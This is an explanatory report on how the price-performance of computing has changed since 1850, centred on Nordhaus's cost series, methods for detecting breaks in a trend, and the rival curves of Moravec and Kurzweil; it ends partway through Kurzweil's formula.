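# Accelerations and slowdowns in the price-performance of computing since the nineteenth century

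## What is measured, and what counts as a change of rate

The price-performance of computing is how much computing performance one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Nordhaus (2007) estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that a dollar bought about seven trillion times as much calculation in 2006 as in 1850, when people still did most calculation by hand.

Price-performance barely changed before the 1940s, then rose quickly. Its growth slowed in the 1960s and 1970s and sped up again in the 1980s and 1990s. Improvement in ordinary processors slowed after about 2005, while AI chips (the graphics processors and other parallel processors that train and run AI models) continued to improve faster. Anyone projecting the future cost of computing has to choose which period to extrapolate from, and the choice is hard because the studies measure different things and report them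 in different units.

### Price-performance and its inverse

Price-performance is performance divided by price, and its inverse is cost per computation. When one doubles, the other halves, so a study of falling costs and a study of rising performance per dollar may describe the same machines.

Studies differ in how they measure both performance and price. For performance, Nordhaus counted how many times a machine could complete a fixed bundle of calculations in a given time, and he set hand calculation equal to one. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 has one unit of computer power. Many later studies count floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the usual measure of arithmetic speed. For price, Nordhaus estimated what it costs to own and run a machine, assuming 10% real interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. Coyle and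 Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used the release price of the processor alone. A whole computer can cost much more than its processor. Nordhaus cites a processor that cost $218 in late 2005 and was part of an $809 desktop machine.

Inflation adjustment matters because a dollar bought more in 1900 than in 2000. If a shop sells the same machine for $1,000 for ten years while general prices rise 3% a year, the machine's real price falls by 26% and its price-performance rises by 34%. In decades when computing costs fell by a third or more each year, 3% inflation makes little difference to the measured rate. In the decades before 1940, when costs fell by about 1% a year, adjusting for inflation can determine whether the data show any progress.

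The measured gain also depends on what the price of computing is compared with. Nordhaus's gain since 1850 is a factor of seven trillion relative to the general price level but 73 trillion relative to wages, because an hour of work came to buy about ten times as many goods. He saw one advantage in using wages, which is that a price index for the whole economy already includes the price of computers.

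### Four quantities that people track

Arguments about whether computing is slowing down often go wrong because the two sides mean different quantities. One is the number of transistors, or tiny electronic switches, on a chip. Moore's law is the observation that this number doubles about every two years. Another is single-thread performance, the speed at which one processor core runs one sequence of instructions. Throughput is the total work a machine completes per unit of time, over all its cores. Performance per dollar is performance divided by price.

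Transistor count, processor speed and price-performance can change at different rates. In a hypothetical case, a company sells three generations of a chip, each with twice as many transistors as the one before. The designers use the additional transistors to add cores, not to make each core faster. The third generation also costs more.

| | First chip | Second chip | Third chip |
|---|---|---|---|
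| Transistors (billions) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Speed of one core | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Throughput | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Price (constant dollars) | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Throughput per $200 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In this chip family, transistor counts and throughput double on schedule, the speed of a single core has stopped increasing, and performance per dollar doubles once and then stalls. Whether progress is rapid, stagnant or slowing therefore depends on the measure.

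Real processors went through a milder version of this. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, broke down a roughly millionfold gain in throughput over some 40 years. Clock rates rose from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz, a factor of about 1,300. Wider data words contributed a factor of about 4, and handling more instructions per clock tick contributed another 10 to 20. The remaining factor of 32 came from using 32 cores instead of one, which only helps programs that can split their work among cores.

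### Growth rates, doubling times and a trap

A quantity that grows by the same proportion every year follows the formula

P(t) = P(0) × e^(gt)

where t is time in years and g is the natural logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of P. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln P(t) = ln P(0) + gt

which is the equation of a straight line with slope g. On a logarithmic chart, where the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, steady exponential growth is therefore a straight line. On an ordinary chart the same growth hugs the floor for years and then shoots up, and it is easy to take the upturn for an acceleration. Only a bend on the logarithmic chart is one.

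The slope g can be converted into other units. If g = 0.45, price-performance grows by a factor of e^0.45 = 1.57 each year, or 57% a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / g = 0.693 / 0.45 = 1.54 years. The base-10 rate is g / ln 10 = 0.45 / 2.303 = 0.195 per year.

| How to state the same trend | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Natural logarithmic rate | g | 0.45 |
| Yearly growth of price-performance | e^g − 1 | 57% |
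| Yearly fall in cost per computation | 1 − e^(−g) | 36% |
| Base-10 logarithmic rate | g / ln 10 | 0.195 |
| Doubling time | ln 2 / g | 1.5 years |
| Time for a tenfold gain | ln 10 / g | 5.1 years |

At 2 or 3% a year, the natural logarithmic rate and the ordinary percentage are nearly equal, but at the rates seen in computing they are far apart. Published studies use both, as well as base-10 logarithmic rates, often under the same label, "percent per year". Nordhaus reports a cost decline of 45.1 percent per year for the decade after 1945, which is a natural logarithmic rate. Coyle and Hampton report an average decline of 19.5 percent per year for processors in 2000–2005, which is a base-10 rate. Multiplying the second figure by 2.303 converts it to a natural rate of 44.9 percent, so the two rates are practically equal, although the decline would appear to have slowed by more than half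 if the published figures were compared directly.

Other studies use measures other than logarithmic rates. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the number of years per tenfold gain and equates a tenfold gain in four years with growth of 77% a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, gives compound annual growth and doubling times.

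When growth is expressed in natural logarithmic rates, the rate for performance per dollar is the rate for performance minus the rate for price. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of NVIDIA's datacenter chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, a rate of 0.485, while release prices doubled about every 5.03 years, a rate of 0.138. The difference is 0.347, so performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Subtracting the ordinary percentages (62 minus 15) gives 47% a year, but the correct figure is about 41%.

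### A rate change is not a level jump

A rate change is a lasting change in the slope on a logarithmic chart, whereas a level jump is a one-time gain after which the old growth rate resumes. Economists have long made this distinction. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, modelled the 1929 crash as a drop in the level of economic series and the period after 1973 as a change in the slope of American output.

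Here are three invented price-performance series that start out identically, doubling every two years.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Level jump after year 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Rate change after year 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

The jump leaves its series permanently four times higher than it would have been, whereas after the rate change that ratio keeps growing. Both series stand at 64 in year 8, so a researcher with data for only years 4 and 8 could not tell them apart. If the researcher picked the wrong one, a forecast for year 12 would be off by a factor of four.

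A jump can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how long the old trend would have taken to deliver the gain, then subtracts the time that actually passed. The jump in the table, from 4 to 32, is three doublings, which would have taken six years on the old trend but took two, so it is a discontinuity of four years. The researchers recorded only discontinuities of ten years or more. That threshold is high for computing, because ten years of progress at a rate of 0.45 is a factor of 90.

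The same researchers use a rule of thumb to decide when fast progress amounts to a new trend. They keep their forecast after one surprising gain and start a new trend after two in a row. Applied to the table, the rule sorts the two series correctly by year 8, when the first has gone back to doubling and the second has quadrupled again.

Some historical trends show a jump, some a change of rate, and some both. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts nuclear weapons as a jump in the energy released per weight of explosive, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Book production in Western Europe shows a change of rate, as its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Superconductors show both a jump and a change of rate. A material found in 1987 put the record temperature 140 years ahead of trend,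 and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

Scatter makes short records less reliable, because machines on sale in the same year differ a good deal in value for money. Suppose the true rate is 0.45, the first machine in a dataset is twice as good as the trend, and the last is half as good. Over four years the measured rate is 0.10, a doubling time of almost seven years. If the first machine is instead half as good as the trend and the last twice as good, the measured rate is 0.80, a doubling time of ten months. Over twenty years, the same deviations would give rates of 0.38 and 0.52.

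### Fitting a line that bends

Researchers who suspect that a rate changed usually fit a spline regression, a line whose slope may change at chosen dates, which statisticians call knots. A made-up example with one knot in 1990 looks like this:

ln P = a + b × (year − 1971) + c × (years since 1990)

The last variable is 0 up to 1990, then 1 in 1991, 2 in 1992 and so on. Its coefficient, c, is the change in the growth rate after 1990. If the fit gives b = 0.20 and c = 0.25, price-performance grew at 0.20 a year before 1990, doubling every three and a half years, and at 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 a year afterwards. With more knots, the growth rate in any period is b plus the coefficients of all earlier knots.

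The researcher chooses where to place the knots. Nordhaus placed one every ten years from 1945 to 1995. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005, because an important source of gains in chip speed had ended around then, and 2015, because it spaced the knots about evenly. They chose the dates themselves rather than using an algorithm because they wanted the same dates in every regression. This is reasonable, but it limits what the results can show about timing. If growth had been 0.45 until 2010 and 0.15 afterward, a line with knots at 2005 and 2015 would show growth of about 0.30 between those years, and a reader would date the start of the slowdown five years too early.

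These splines also have no term for a level jump. A fourfold jump inside a ten-year stretch adds about 0.14 a year to average growth over that stretch, and the return to the usual rate then looks like a slowdown. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during school closures, sets out a regression with separate coefficients for a level jump and a change of slope. The regression needs at least two observations on each side of the break, and many more if the data are noisy.

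### Testing for a break at an unknown date

A spline measures a bend at a date someone has chosen. A trend-break test is a way to judge whether there was a bend at all, and if so when. The classic version, the Chow test, also starts from a fixed date. The researcher fits one line to the whole series and then two separate lines, one on each side of the date, and compares the squared errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would produce:

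F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − m)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line, S₂ is the sum with two lines, k is the number of coefficients that may change, n is the number of observations, and m is the total number of coefficients in the two-line fit.

The made-up series used earlier has 40 yearly observations from 1971 to 2010, some random scatter, and a true change in 1990. Fitting one line to the whole series leaves a sum of squared errors of about 24. Splitting at 1990 cuts the sum to 3.3 and gives an F of 113. But splitting at 1980, when nothing changed, still cuts it to 9.5 and gives an F of 27, far above the usual threshold of a little over 3. A researcher who had a theory about 1980 would think the data had confirmed it. Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result at a chosen date may reflect a change at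 another date.

The remedy is to compute F for every candidate date and keep the largest. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, trace the idea to Richard Quandt in 1960 and its general treatment to Donald Andrews in 1993. Testing many dates makes a large F more likely to arise by chance, so the largest F has to exceed a much higher critical value than an F computed for a single date. The best estimate of the break date is the year that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors. In the example that is 1990, but 1989 and 1991 do almost as well, so the break can only be dated to around 1990. Nordhaus dated the great break in his own series to 1944, but he also could not firmly separate that year from its neighbours.

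The method has weaknesses that matter for computing data. It can report a break when the slope only drifted over many years, and it finds breaks too often in small samples. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) tested American GDP from 1960 to 2011 and found a break that was significant at the 1% level by standard tables, but in simulated data without a break, a test value that large occurred about 11% of the time. Two accepted ways of calculating a 90% confidence interval for the date of the possible break gave 1979 to 1982 and 1981 to 2011.

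Changes of rate are hardest to detect near the ends of a series. The lines fitted before and after a change each need enough points, so the usual search skips the first and last 15% of the observations. In the 40-year example, the search would run from 1976 to 2004 and would probably miss a change in 2007. Hansen points out that the end of the series is the critical period for forecasting.

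## Nordhaus's cost series from hand calculation to the personal computer

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, compared the cost of computation by clerks, adding machines, mainframes and personal computers on a single scale from 1850 to 2006. The final version of his series covers 253 devices. From the 1940s, the cost of a computation fell by about a third a year for about three decades, then more slowly for about ten years, and then faster than ever from the mid-1980s. The rate changed more in 1985 than in 1945.

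### One scale for clerks and computers

No single test can run on both an adding machine and a PC, so Nordhaus chained several measures and set the speed of hand calculation at 1. For the earliest devices, he compared how long each took to add two numbers. Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War only added, and he assumed their operators multiplied by adding repeatedly.

To connect adding machines with computers he used a formula by Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, which estimates how much information a machine produces per second:

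power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

Word length is the number of bits a machine handles at once. The denominator is the average time per operation in a program with seven additions for every multiplication. Speed affects the result most. A machine that becomes ten times faster scores ten times higher, but doubling the memory of a 32-bit machine from 1,024 to 2,048 raises its score by only 3%, because the numerator goes from 32 to 33.

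For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. Knight also counted the time a machine spends reading data in and writing results out, and he calibrated the formula to the actual performance of different machines. In an earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), Nordhaus adds that Knight took his mix of operations from 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs on IBM machines, and that there appears to be no trace of his data. For later machines Nordhaus used benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks. The most recent was SPEC2000, whose 26 programs include chess, file compression, word processing and a calculation from particle physics.

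When two measures cover the same machine, the ratio of its two scores converts one scale into the other. The VAX 11-780, a minicomputer from the late 1970s, is one such machine. The industry conventionally rates it at one million instructions per second, and Nordhaus rates it at about 150 million times the power of a person calculating by hand.

Errors compound along a chain like this, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. His colleague Ray Fair ran 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Applying Moravec's formula to those times makes the machine 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as hand calculation, while the chained index gives 4.1 × 10¹¹. The difference is about 15%, or 0.1% a year over a century and a half.

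This check is good evidence for the total gain but weaker evidence for the timing of changes in between, because it compares only the two ends of the chain, and only on arithmetic. If the index overstated the performance of 1970 computers by a factor of three and a later link corrected the error, the check would give the same result, but the growth rates on either side of 1970 would be wrong.

### From speed to cost

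To get from speed to cost, Nordhaus worked out what an hour of machine time costs:

cost per hour = price × (0.10 + 0.10) / 2,000 + operating cost per hour

The first 0.10 is the real interest rate, the second is the yearly depreciation rate, and 2,000 is the number of hours of use in a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before staff and other running costs. Dividing the hourly cost by the number of computations in an hour gives the cost of one computation.

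Nordhaus guessed the depreciation rate, assuming 30% in a draft of *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) and 20% in the 2002 version. The choice hardly affects growth rates, because a higher rate raises the capital cost of every machine in the same proportion. Even if true depreciation had risen from 10% to 40% over the twentieth century, raising the yearly capital cost from 20% of the price to 50%, correcting for it would change the measured trend by less than one percentage point a year.

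Costs in one of Nordhaus's 2001 charts differ from those in other sources by about seven orders of magnitude, probably because he spread a yearly cost over 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds, whereas other series divide a machine's purchase price by its speed. That alone produces a gap of about the right size. AI Impacts, which noticed the discrepancy, suspected a mislabelled axis.

Hand calculation costs $458 per million computations in 2006 prices. At one computation per second, a million of them take 278 hours, so the figure amounts to a wage of $1.65 an hour. By 2006 the cost had fallen to about $0.00000000006, which is the sevenfold-trillion gain in price-performance. (The conclusion of the 2007 paper gives the gain in constant dollars as two trillion, but in the paper's own results two trillion is the gain in speed.)

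The table shows the median device of each period. The last column gives the yearly fall in cost since the row above, as a natural logarithmic rate.

| Period | Speed (hand = 1) | Cost of a million computations (2006 dollars) | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 1 | 458 | |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 | 3.8% |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 | 1.1% |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 26 | 5.3% |
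| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 0.76 | 38.9% |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 0.034 | 42.7% |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | 0.00059 | 31.1% |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 0.000047 | 28.8% |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | 0.000000021 | 74.2% |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 0.00000000014 | 60.6% |

The original prints the cost for the 1950s as $76.40. That would be a threefold rise since the 1940s, but the growth rates in Nordhaus's next table fit only $0.764.

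### Two accelerations

Medians discard information, so Nordhaus also fitted his ten-year spline to 235 of the devices. The t-statistic in the last column is the change in the growth rate at the start of the period divided by the standard error of that change. An absolute value of about 2 or more is significant at the 5% level.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (natural log) | Doubling time of price-performance | Gain over the period | t-statistic of the change |
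|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | | |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 91 times | 6.8 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 70 times | 0.2 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 38 times | 0.6 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 9 times | 1.9 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1,700 times | 6.3 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 800 times | 1.2 |

Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically significant. The first raised the yearly rate of improvement by 44.5 percentage points and the second by 52.7. The amount of computing a dollar bought grew about ninefold in the decade before 1985 and about 1,700-fold in the decade after.

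None of the slowdowns is statistically significant, although the one in 1975 comes close. There could still have been a real slowdown, because each t-statistic covers only the change from one decade to the next. The rate fell by 23.5 points in three steps between 1945–1955 and 1975–1985, and these declines could be significant together even if each is within the noise.

The cost of computing fell by an average of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year afterwards. Rapid progress was therefore under way before Gordon Moore made his observation about transistor counts in 1965. Nordhaus gives the doubling time in Moore's revised forecast of 1975 as 18 months, but Moore wrote two years. Relative to wages, the price of computing fell by 47% a year in the six decades after the Second World War, compared with 6% a year for electricity in the half-century after its introduction.

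Nordhaus's search for a break dated the first acceleration to roughly 1944, and the 2002 version, with 187 devices, puts it at around 1940. This imprecision is unsurprising given the scatter in the data. In the 2002 regression, a typical machine lies above or below the fitted line by a factor of about three and a half, which is almost three years of progress at the post-war rate.

Nordhaus did not search for a second break in the same way. The 1985 date is one of his evenly spaced knots. In the 2002 version, the knots fall at the start of each decade, and the acceleration appears at 1980.

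### Why cost fell so little before the war

Fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed in the 1870s, and manufacturers had produced about 910,000 by 1920. Yet Nordhaus estimates that general capability rose by perhaps a factor of ten from the skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. In a comparison Burroughs published in 1909, a clerk with an adding machine took a minute and a half to add a column of figures that took nine minutes by hand. As late as 1946, in a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion with an abacus beat the American army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four of five rounds.

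Cost fell even less than speed rose because the machines needed operators. In the 2002 appendix, which lists every device separately, the Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 is 4.5 times cheaper per calculation than hand work. The machine accounts for only 18% of the remaining cost, and nearly all the rest is the operator's time.

The regressions do not clearly show that cost was falling before 1945. The estimated pre-1945 decline of 0.6% a year has a standard error of 1.0, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2.6% a year to a rise of 1.4%. In the 2002 regression, costs rise by 1.5% a year until 1940. A few doubtful entries probably push the estimated trend upward. The appendix lists four large accounting and calculating machines from 1919 to 1929 that cost roughly five to eleven times as much per calculation as a clerk in 1890. All four figures come from Moravec's list and were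 not recalculated from original sources. Businesses may have bought such machines for their printed records or their accuracy, but the figures look wrong as measures of the cost of arithmetic.

### The 1940s: a jump and a change of rate

In the 1940s, engineers first replaced gears with relays, which are mechanical switches operated by an electric current. They then replaced relays with vacuum tubes, which switch a current far faster because they have no moving parts. At the end of the decade they built the first stored-program computers, which keep their instructions in the same memory as their data, so a new task no longer requires rewiring.

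All this raised the growth rate as well as the level. After a one-time jump, growth would have returned to its old rate of a few percent a year, but cost fell by 39% a year between the median machines of the 1940s and the 1950s, and by 43% a year between those of the 1950s and the 1960s.

There may have been a jump as well. One way to find out is to extend the later trend backwards and see where it meets the pre-war level. The median machine of the 1950s dates from about 1955 and cost $0.76 per million computations. Going back at 43% a year, cost reaches the pre-war figure of $92 after

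ln(92 / 0.76) / 0.43 = 11 years

which is 1944. The two lines meet at the break, and no gap remains for a jump to fill. On this evidence the 1940s brought a pure change of rate.

The median for the 1940s combines relay and vacuum-tube machines, which had little in common except their date. The following figures for individual machines, from the 2002 appendix, show a different pattern.

| Machine | Year | Technology | Additions per second | Calculations per dollar (hand work in 1890 = 1) |
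|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burroughs Model 9 | 1905 | Mechanical | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| IBM 601 | 1933 | Electromechanical | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Relays | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Zuse Z4 | 1945 | Relays | 2 | 10 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | Vacuum tubes | 5,000 | 250 |
| Harvard Mark II | 1948 | Relays | 8 | 4 |
| EDSAC | 1949 | Vacuum tubes, stored program | 710 | 1,400 |
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | Vacuum tubes, stored program | 3,500 | 650 |

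Relay machines gave no more calculations per dollar than a good adding machine. The Harvard Mark I cost $200,000 and gave about as many calculations per dollar as a Victorian clerk. ENIAC, an electronic computer built for the American army, cost two and a half times as much as the Mark I but added 1,500 times as fast. The gain came with the vacuum tube, and relay machines did not catch up later. The best one in the appendix, the Zuse Z5 of 1952, still gave less than a tenth as many calculations per dollar as ENIAC had six years earlier.

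The immediate gain from stored programs is less clear. EDSAC, built at Cambridge, did very well, but the Manchester Mark I of the same year also stored its program and gave slightly fewer calculations per dollar than ENIAC, which did not store its program. This result may reflect the index more than the machines, because Nordhaus's early measures cover arithmetic speed, memory, and input and output, but not the days a stored program saves when the user wants to run something else.

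In the 2002 version, the cost per calculation of representative machines fell by a factor of 110 between about 1940 and about 1950, a jump equal to ten years of progress at the post-war rate. From 1950 to 1960 it fell by a factor of 16, or 28% a year. The 1940s therefore brought both a jump and a lasting change of rate. The backward projection missed the jump because electronic machines started far ahead of the later trend line but at first improved more slowly than the trend, so the median machine was back on the line by the mid-1950s.

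The spline has no term for a jump, so its growth rate for 1945–1955 includes some of the hundredfold gain. Electronic computers probably improved at a rate closer to 28% a year than to 45% in their first decade. If so, the gentle slowdown that the spline shows after 1955 may be entirely an artifact of the jump.

### The slowdown of 1960–1979

Nordhaus wrote that he could not determine when or why growth slowed between 1960 and 1979. His 2002 version shows why. In it, he estimated growth by decade in two ways, from a regression on all 187 machines and from a few representative machines around the start of each decade. Here are both as natural logarithmic rates.

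| Yearly fall in cost | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all machines | 46% | 26% | 25% | 53% | 59% |
| Representative machines | 27% | 45% | 20% | 52% | 58% |

The two methods agree closely from 1970 onward but disagree about earlier decades. The regression shows the 1960s as a slow decade, while the representative machines show them as the fastest decade until the 1980s. The 2001 draft, which uses 107 devices, shows the 1960s as the slowest decade after the war, while the 2007 spline has its low point in 1975–1985. The 1970s were slow in every version. In 2002, Nordhaus described the slowdown of 1960 as statistically significant, but its t-statistic was 1.89, just short of the usual threshold.

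A mixed sample can show a slowdown simply because it shifts from one type of computer to another, even if no type improved more slowly. Comparing machines of a single kind avoids this problem. The 2002 appendix includes three large IBM computers that each cost roughly $7 million to $10 million in 1996 prices, with performance calculated by the same method: the 704 of 1956, the 360/65 of 1965 and the 370/168-3 of 1975. Cost per calculation fell by 52% a year between the first two and by only 15% a year between the last two. Progress in IBM's large machines therefore did slow sharply, starting in the mid-1960s.

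IBM's pricing may explain part of this. Cost per calculation fell faster for minicomputers from its smaller rival Digital, by 29% a year between the PDP-11/20 of 1970 and the VAX 780 of 1978. That was still much slower than the decline in the 1980s.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study that AI Impacts summarises, also found that performance per dollar grew more slowly in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up. But they used a list of processors by the computer scientist John McCallum, and Nordhaus took many of his later machines from the same list, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the datasets were independent.

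### The acceleration of the 1980s

The changing sample is a bigger worry for the 1980s, when personal computers displaced larger machines. The median device of that decade had half as much memory as that of the 1970s and was only twice as fast, but it was far cheaper and gave much better value. According to the 2002 appendix, a calculation in 1985 cost 33 times as much on Digital's VAX 785 as on IBM's PC/AT. A sample that moved from VAXes to PCs would therefore show a large gain even if neither machine had improved.

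The acceleration also appears among PCs alone. From the first IBM PC in 1981 to the PC/AT in 1985, cost per calculation fell by 25% a year, a doubling time of 2.7 years. From the PC/AT to a desktop of 1995 it fell by 58% a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years, and the decline continued at that rate until 2000. These rates are rough because each period has only one machine at each end. If the PC/AT's cost per calculation was twice the trend and the 1995 machine's was half, the true rate for the decade was 44% a year, which is still a clear acceleration. The mix of machines may therefore have exaggerated the change of the mid-1980s, but it did not create it.

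Growth in clock speed, which does not depend on any benchmark, also accelerated. The clock rate of the median machine rose by 4% a year between the 1970s and the 1980s and by 30% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s. The change in the sample affects this measure too, since early PCs had slow clocks, but the acceleration was not an artifact of the SPEC tests.

The size of the acceleration is less certain. Nordhaus compared his index with WorldBench, a test that the magazine *PC World* ran on ordinary office and home software. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew by 62% a year on his index and by 52% on WorldBench. Two magazine-style tests of the same 30 machines in 1998 and 1999 differed even more, showing yearly growth of 38% and 24%, and nobody could explain the difference to him. None of these tests weights its tasks by how much people use them.

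Two academic studies that Nordhaus cites found that the real price of personal computers, adjusted for quality, fell by 37 to 38% a year in the 1990s. His own series fell by 57.5% a year in 1990–2002. Much of the gap is probably because those studies priced the whole PC, including disks, ports and assembly, which do not get cheaper as fast as calculation does. The WorldBench figure of 52% a year is therefore a more informative lower estimate for the cost of calculation itself, and it is still more than twice the rate that Nordhaus found for 1975–1985.

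Nordhaus found it striking that the fastest progress came without a new basic design. Computers of the 1990s still followed the stored-program plan of 1946, and their processors descended from Intel's first microprocessor of 1971. Growth had changed when a new kind of switch arrived in the 1940s, but there was no comparable break when the transistor and the microprocessor were introduced. The microprocessor had been on sale for over a decade before growth accelerated sharply.

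### Could bad data have produced the break?

For machines after 1945, Nordhaus could draw on army surveys of computers, Knight's studies and McCallum's list. The earlier data are much worse. He and his assistant Eric Weese gathered performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates of a single early machine's speed differ by as much as a factor of three.

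The notes to the 2002 appendix explain where some of the numbers come from. The price given for the Zuse Z1, from 1938, is the cost of rebuilding it in 1989. The price of the Z3 leaves out labour, because Konrad Zuse built it himself. Sources give costs for the Harvard Mark I ranging from $200,000 to $500,000. For EDSAC, the evidence supports a cost between £2,500 and $1 million, and Nordhaus used $100,000. A staffing estimate for another British computer comes with a warning that it is based on almost no evidence and "should not be used".

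The price data for adding machines and early computers also differ in kind, which archival research can't fix. Adding machines have list prices because anyone could buy one. Many computers of the 1940s were one-of-a-kind, and the only figure for them is what a government or university spent, which sometimes includes research costs.

Errors of a factor of three can do real damage to the pre-war growth rate. Suppose the late nineteenth-century machines really cost three times as much per calculation as Nordhaus thought, and those of 1900–1939 a third as much. The two median machines are about 42 years apart, so the true rate between them would be

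1.1% + ln(9) / 42 = 6.3% a year

instead of 1.1%. That would turn near-stagnation into respectable progress. It would still leave growth at about a sixth of the 39% a year that followed in the 1940s and 1950s. To remove the break altogether, the data would have to be wrong by a factor of about eight million, all in the same direction. The price of a clerk's time and the speed of an adding machine are not that uncertain.

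The same errors make the date less certain. At 45% a year, a factor of three equals 2.4 years of progress, so a few wrong prices in the early 1940s could easily move the best estimate from 1944 to 1942 or 1946. The errors also make the size of the jump less certain, but they hardly cast doubt on whether it happened. If EDSAC had cost $1 million instead of $100,000, it would still have given more than 30 times as many calculations per dollar as the Burroughs Model 9.

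The change in tasks is a more interesting objection because it affects what the series means. The series measures the cost of adding up a column of figures in 1900 and the cost of running a chess program or a crash simulation in 2000. Nordhaus considered what would happen if the tasks were held fixed. With addition alone, the result is almost the same, since computer power and addition speed grew at nearly equal rates from 1900 to 1978. With modern tasks, the fall in cost would be even steeper, because no earlier machine could have done them at any reasonable price. The break of the 1940s remains with either set of tasks. This argument gives less support to the acceleration of the 1980s, because the comparison with addition ends in 1978.

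Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, extended the series to 2014 and reported that cost had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940. He must mean that performance per dollar grew by 53% a year, which is a natural rate of 43%. A cost that fell by 53% every year would shrink by a factor of 10²⁴ in that time, and his whole chart spans only 16 powers of ten. He thought chips might have been gaining speed more slowly over the last decade, but that parallel and cloud computing and better software had made up for it in many uses. Coyle and Hampton, with data for more recent years, find that cost began to fall more slowly in the mid-2010s.

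## Other long series: one sharp break or gradual acceleration

Well-known charts by Hans Moravec, whose formula Nordhaus borrowed, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil cover much of the same history as Nordhaus's series, but neither man saw a break in it. Both thought that computing had sped up gradually as engineers moved from gears to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Nordhaus instead found two abrupt accelerations, in the mid-1940s and the mid-1980s. A century of gradual acceleration would lead a forecaster to expect even faster growth, but two abrupt changes give little indication of when the next will come, or whether growth will then speed up or slow down.

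### Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought, in millions of instructions per second, for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. By his account, mechanical and electromechanical calculators became a thousand times faster than hand calculation between 1900 and 1940. The computation available at a given cost then rose a millionfold by 1980, doubling about every two years. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, and Moravec thought there were hints in the chart that it would shorten further.

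Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS and that $1,000 would buy this much in the 2020s. His book chapter *Power and Presence* (1998) puts the personal computers of 1997 at just over 100 MIPS, so the forecast required about 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, computers would have reached the target in 2017. Moravec's date therefore left room for a slowdown, although he said it followed from the rate at the time.

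Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used 49 "famous" calculators and computers and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. In his view, each technology follows an S-curve of slow growth, fast growth and then saturation, and a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post by the investor Steve Jurvetson, adds that wars and depressions did not meaningfully change the trajectory.

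Kurzweil fitted this formula, in which S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

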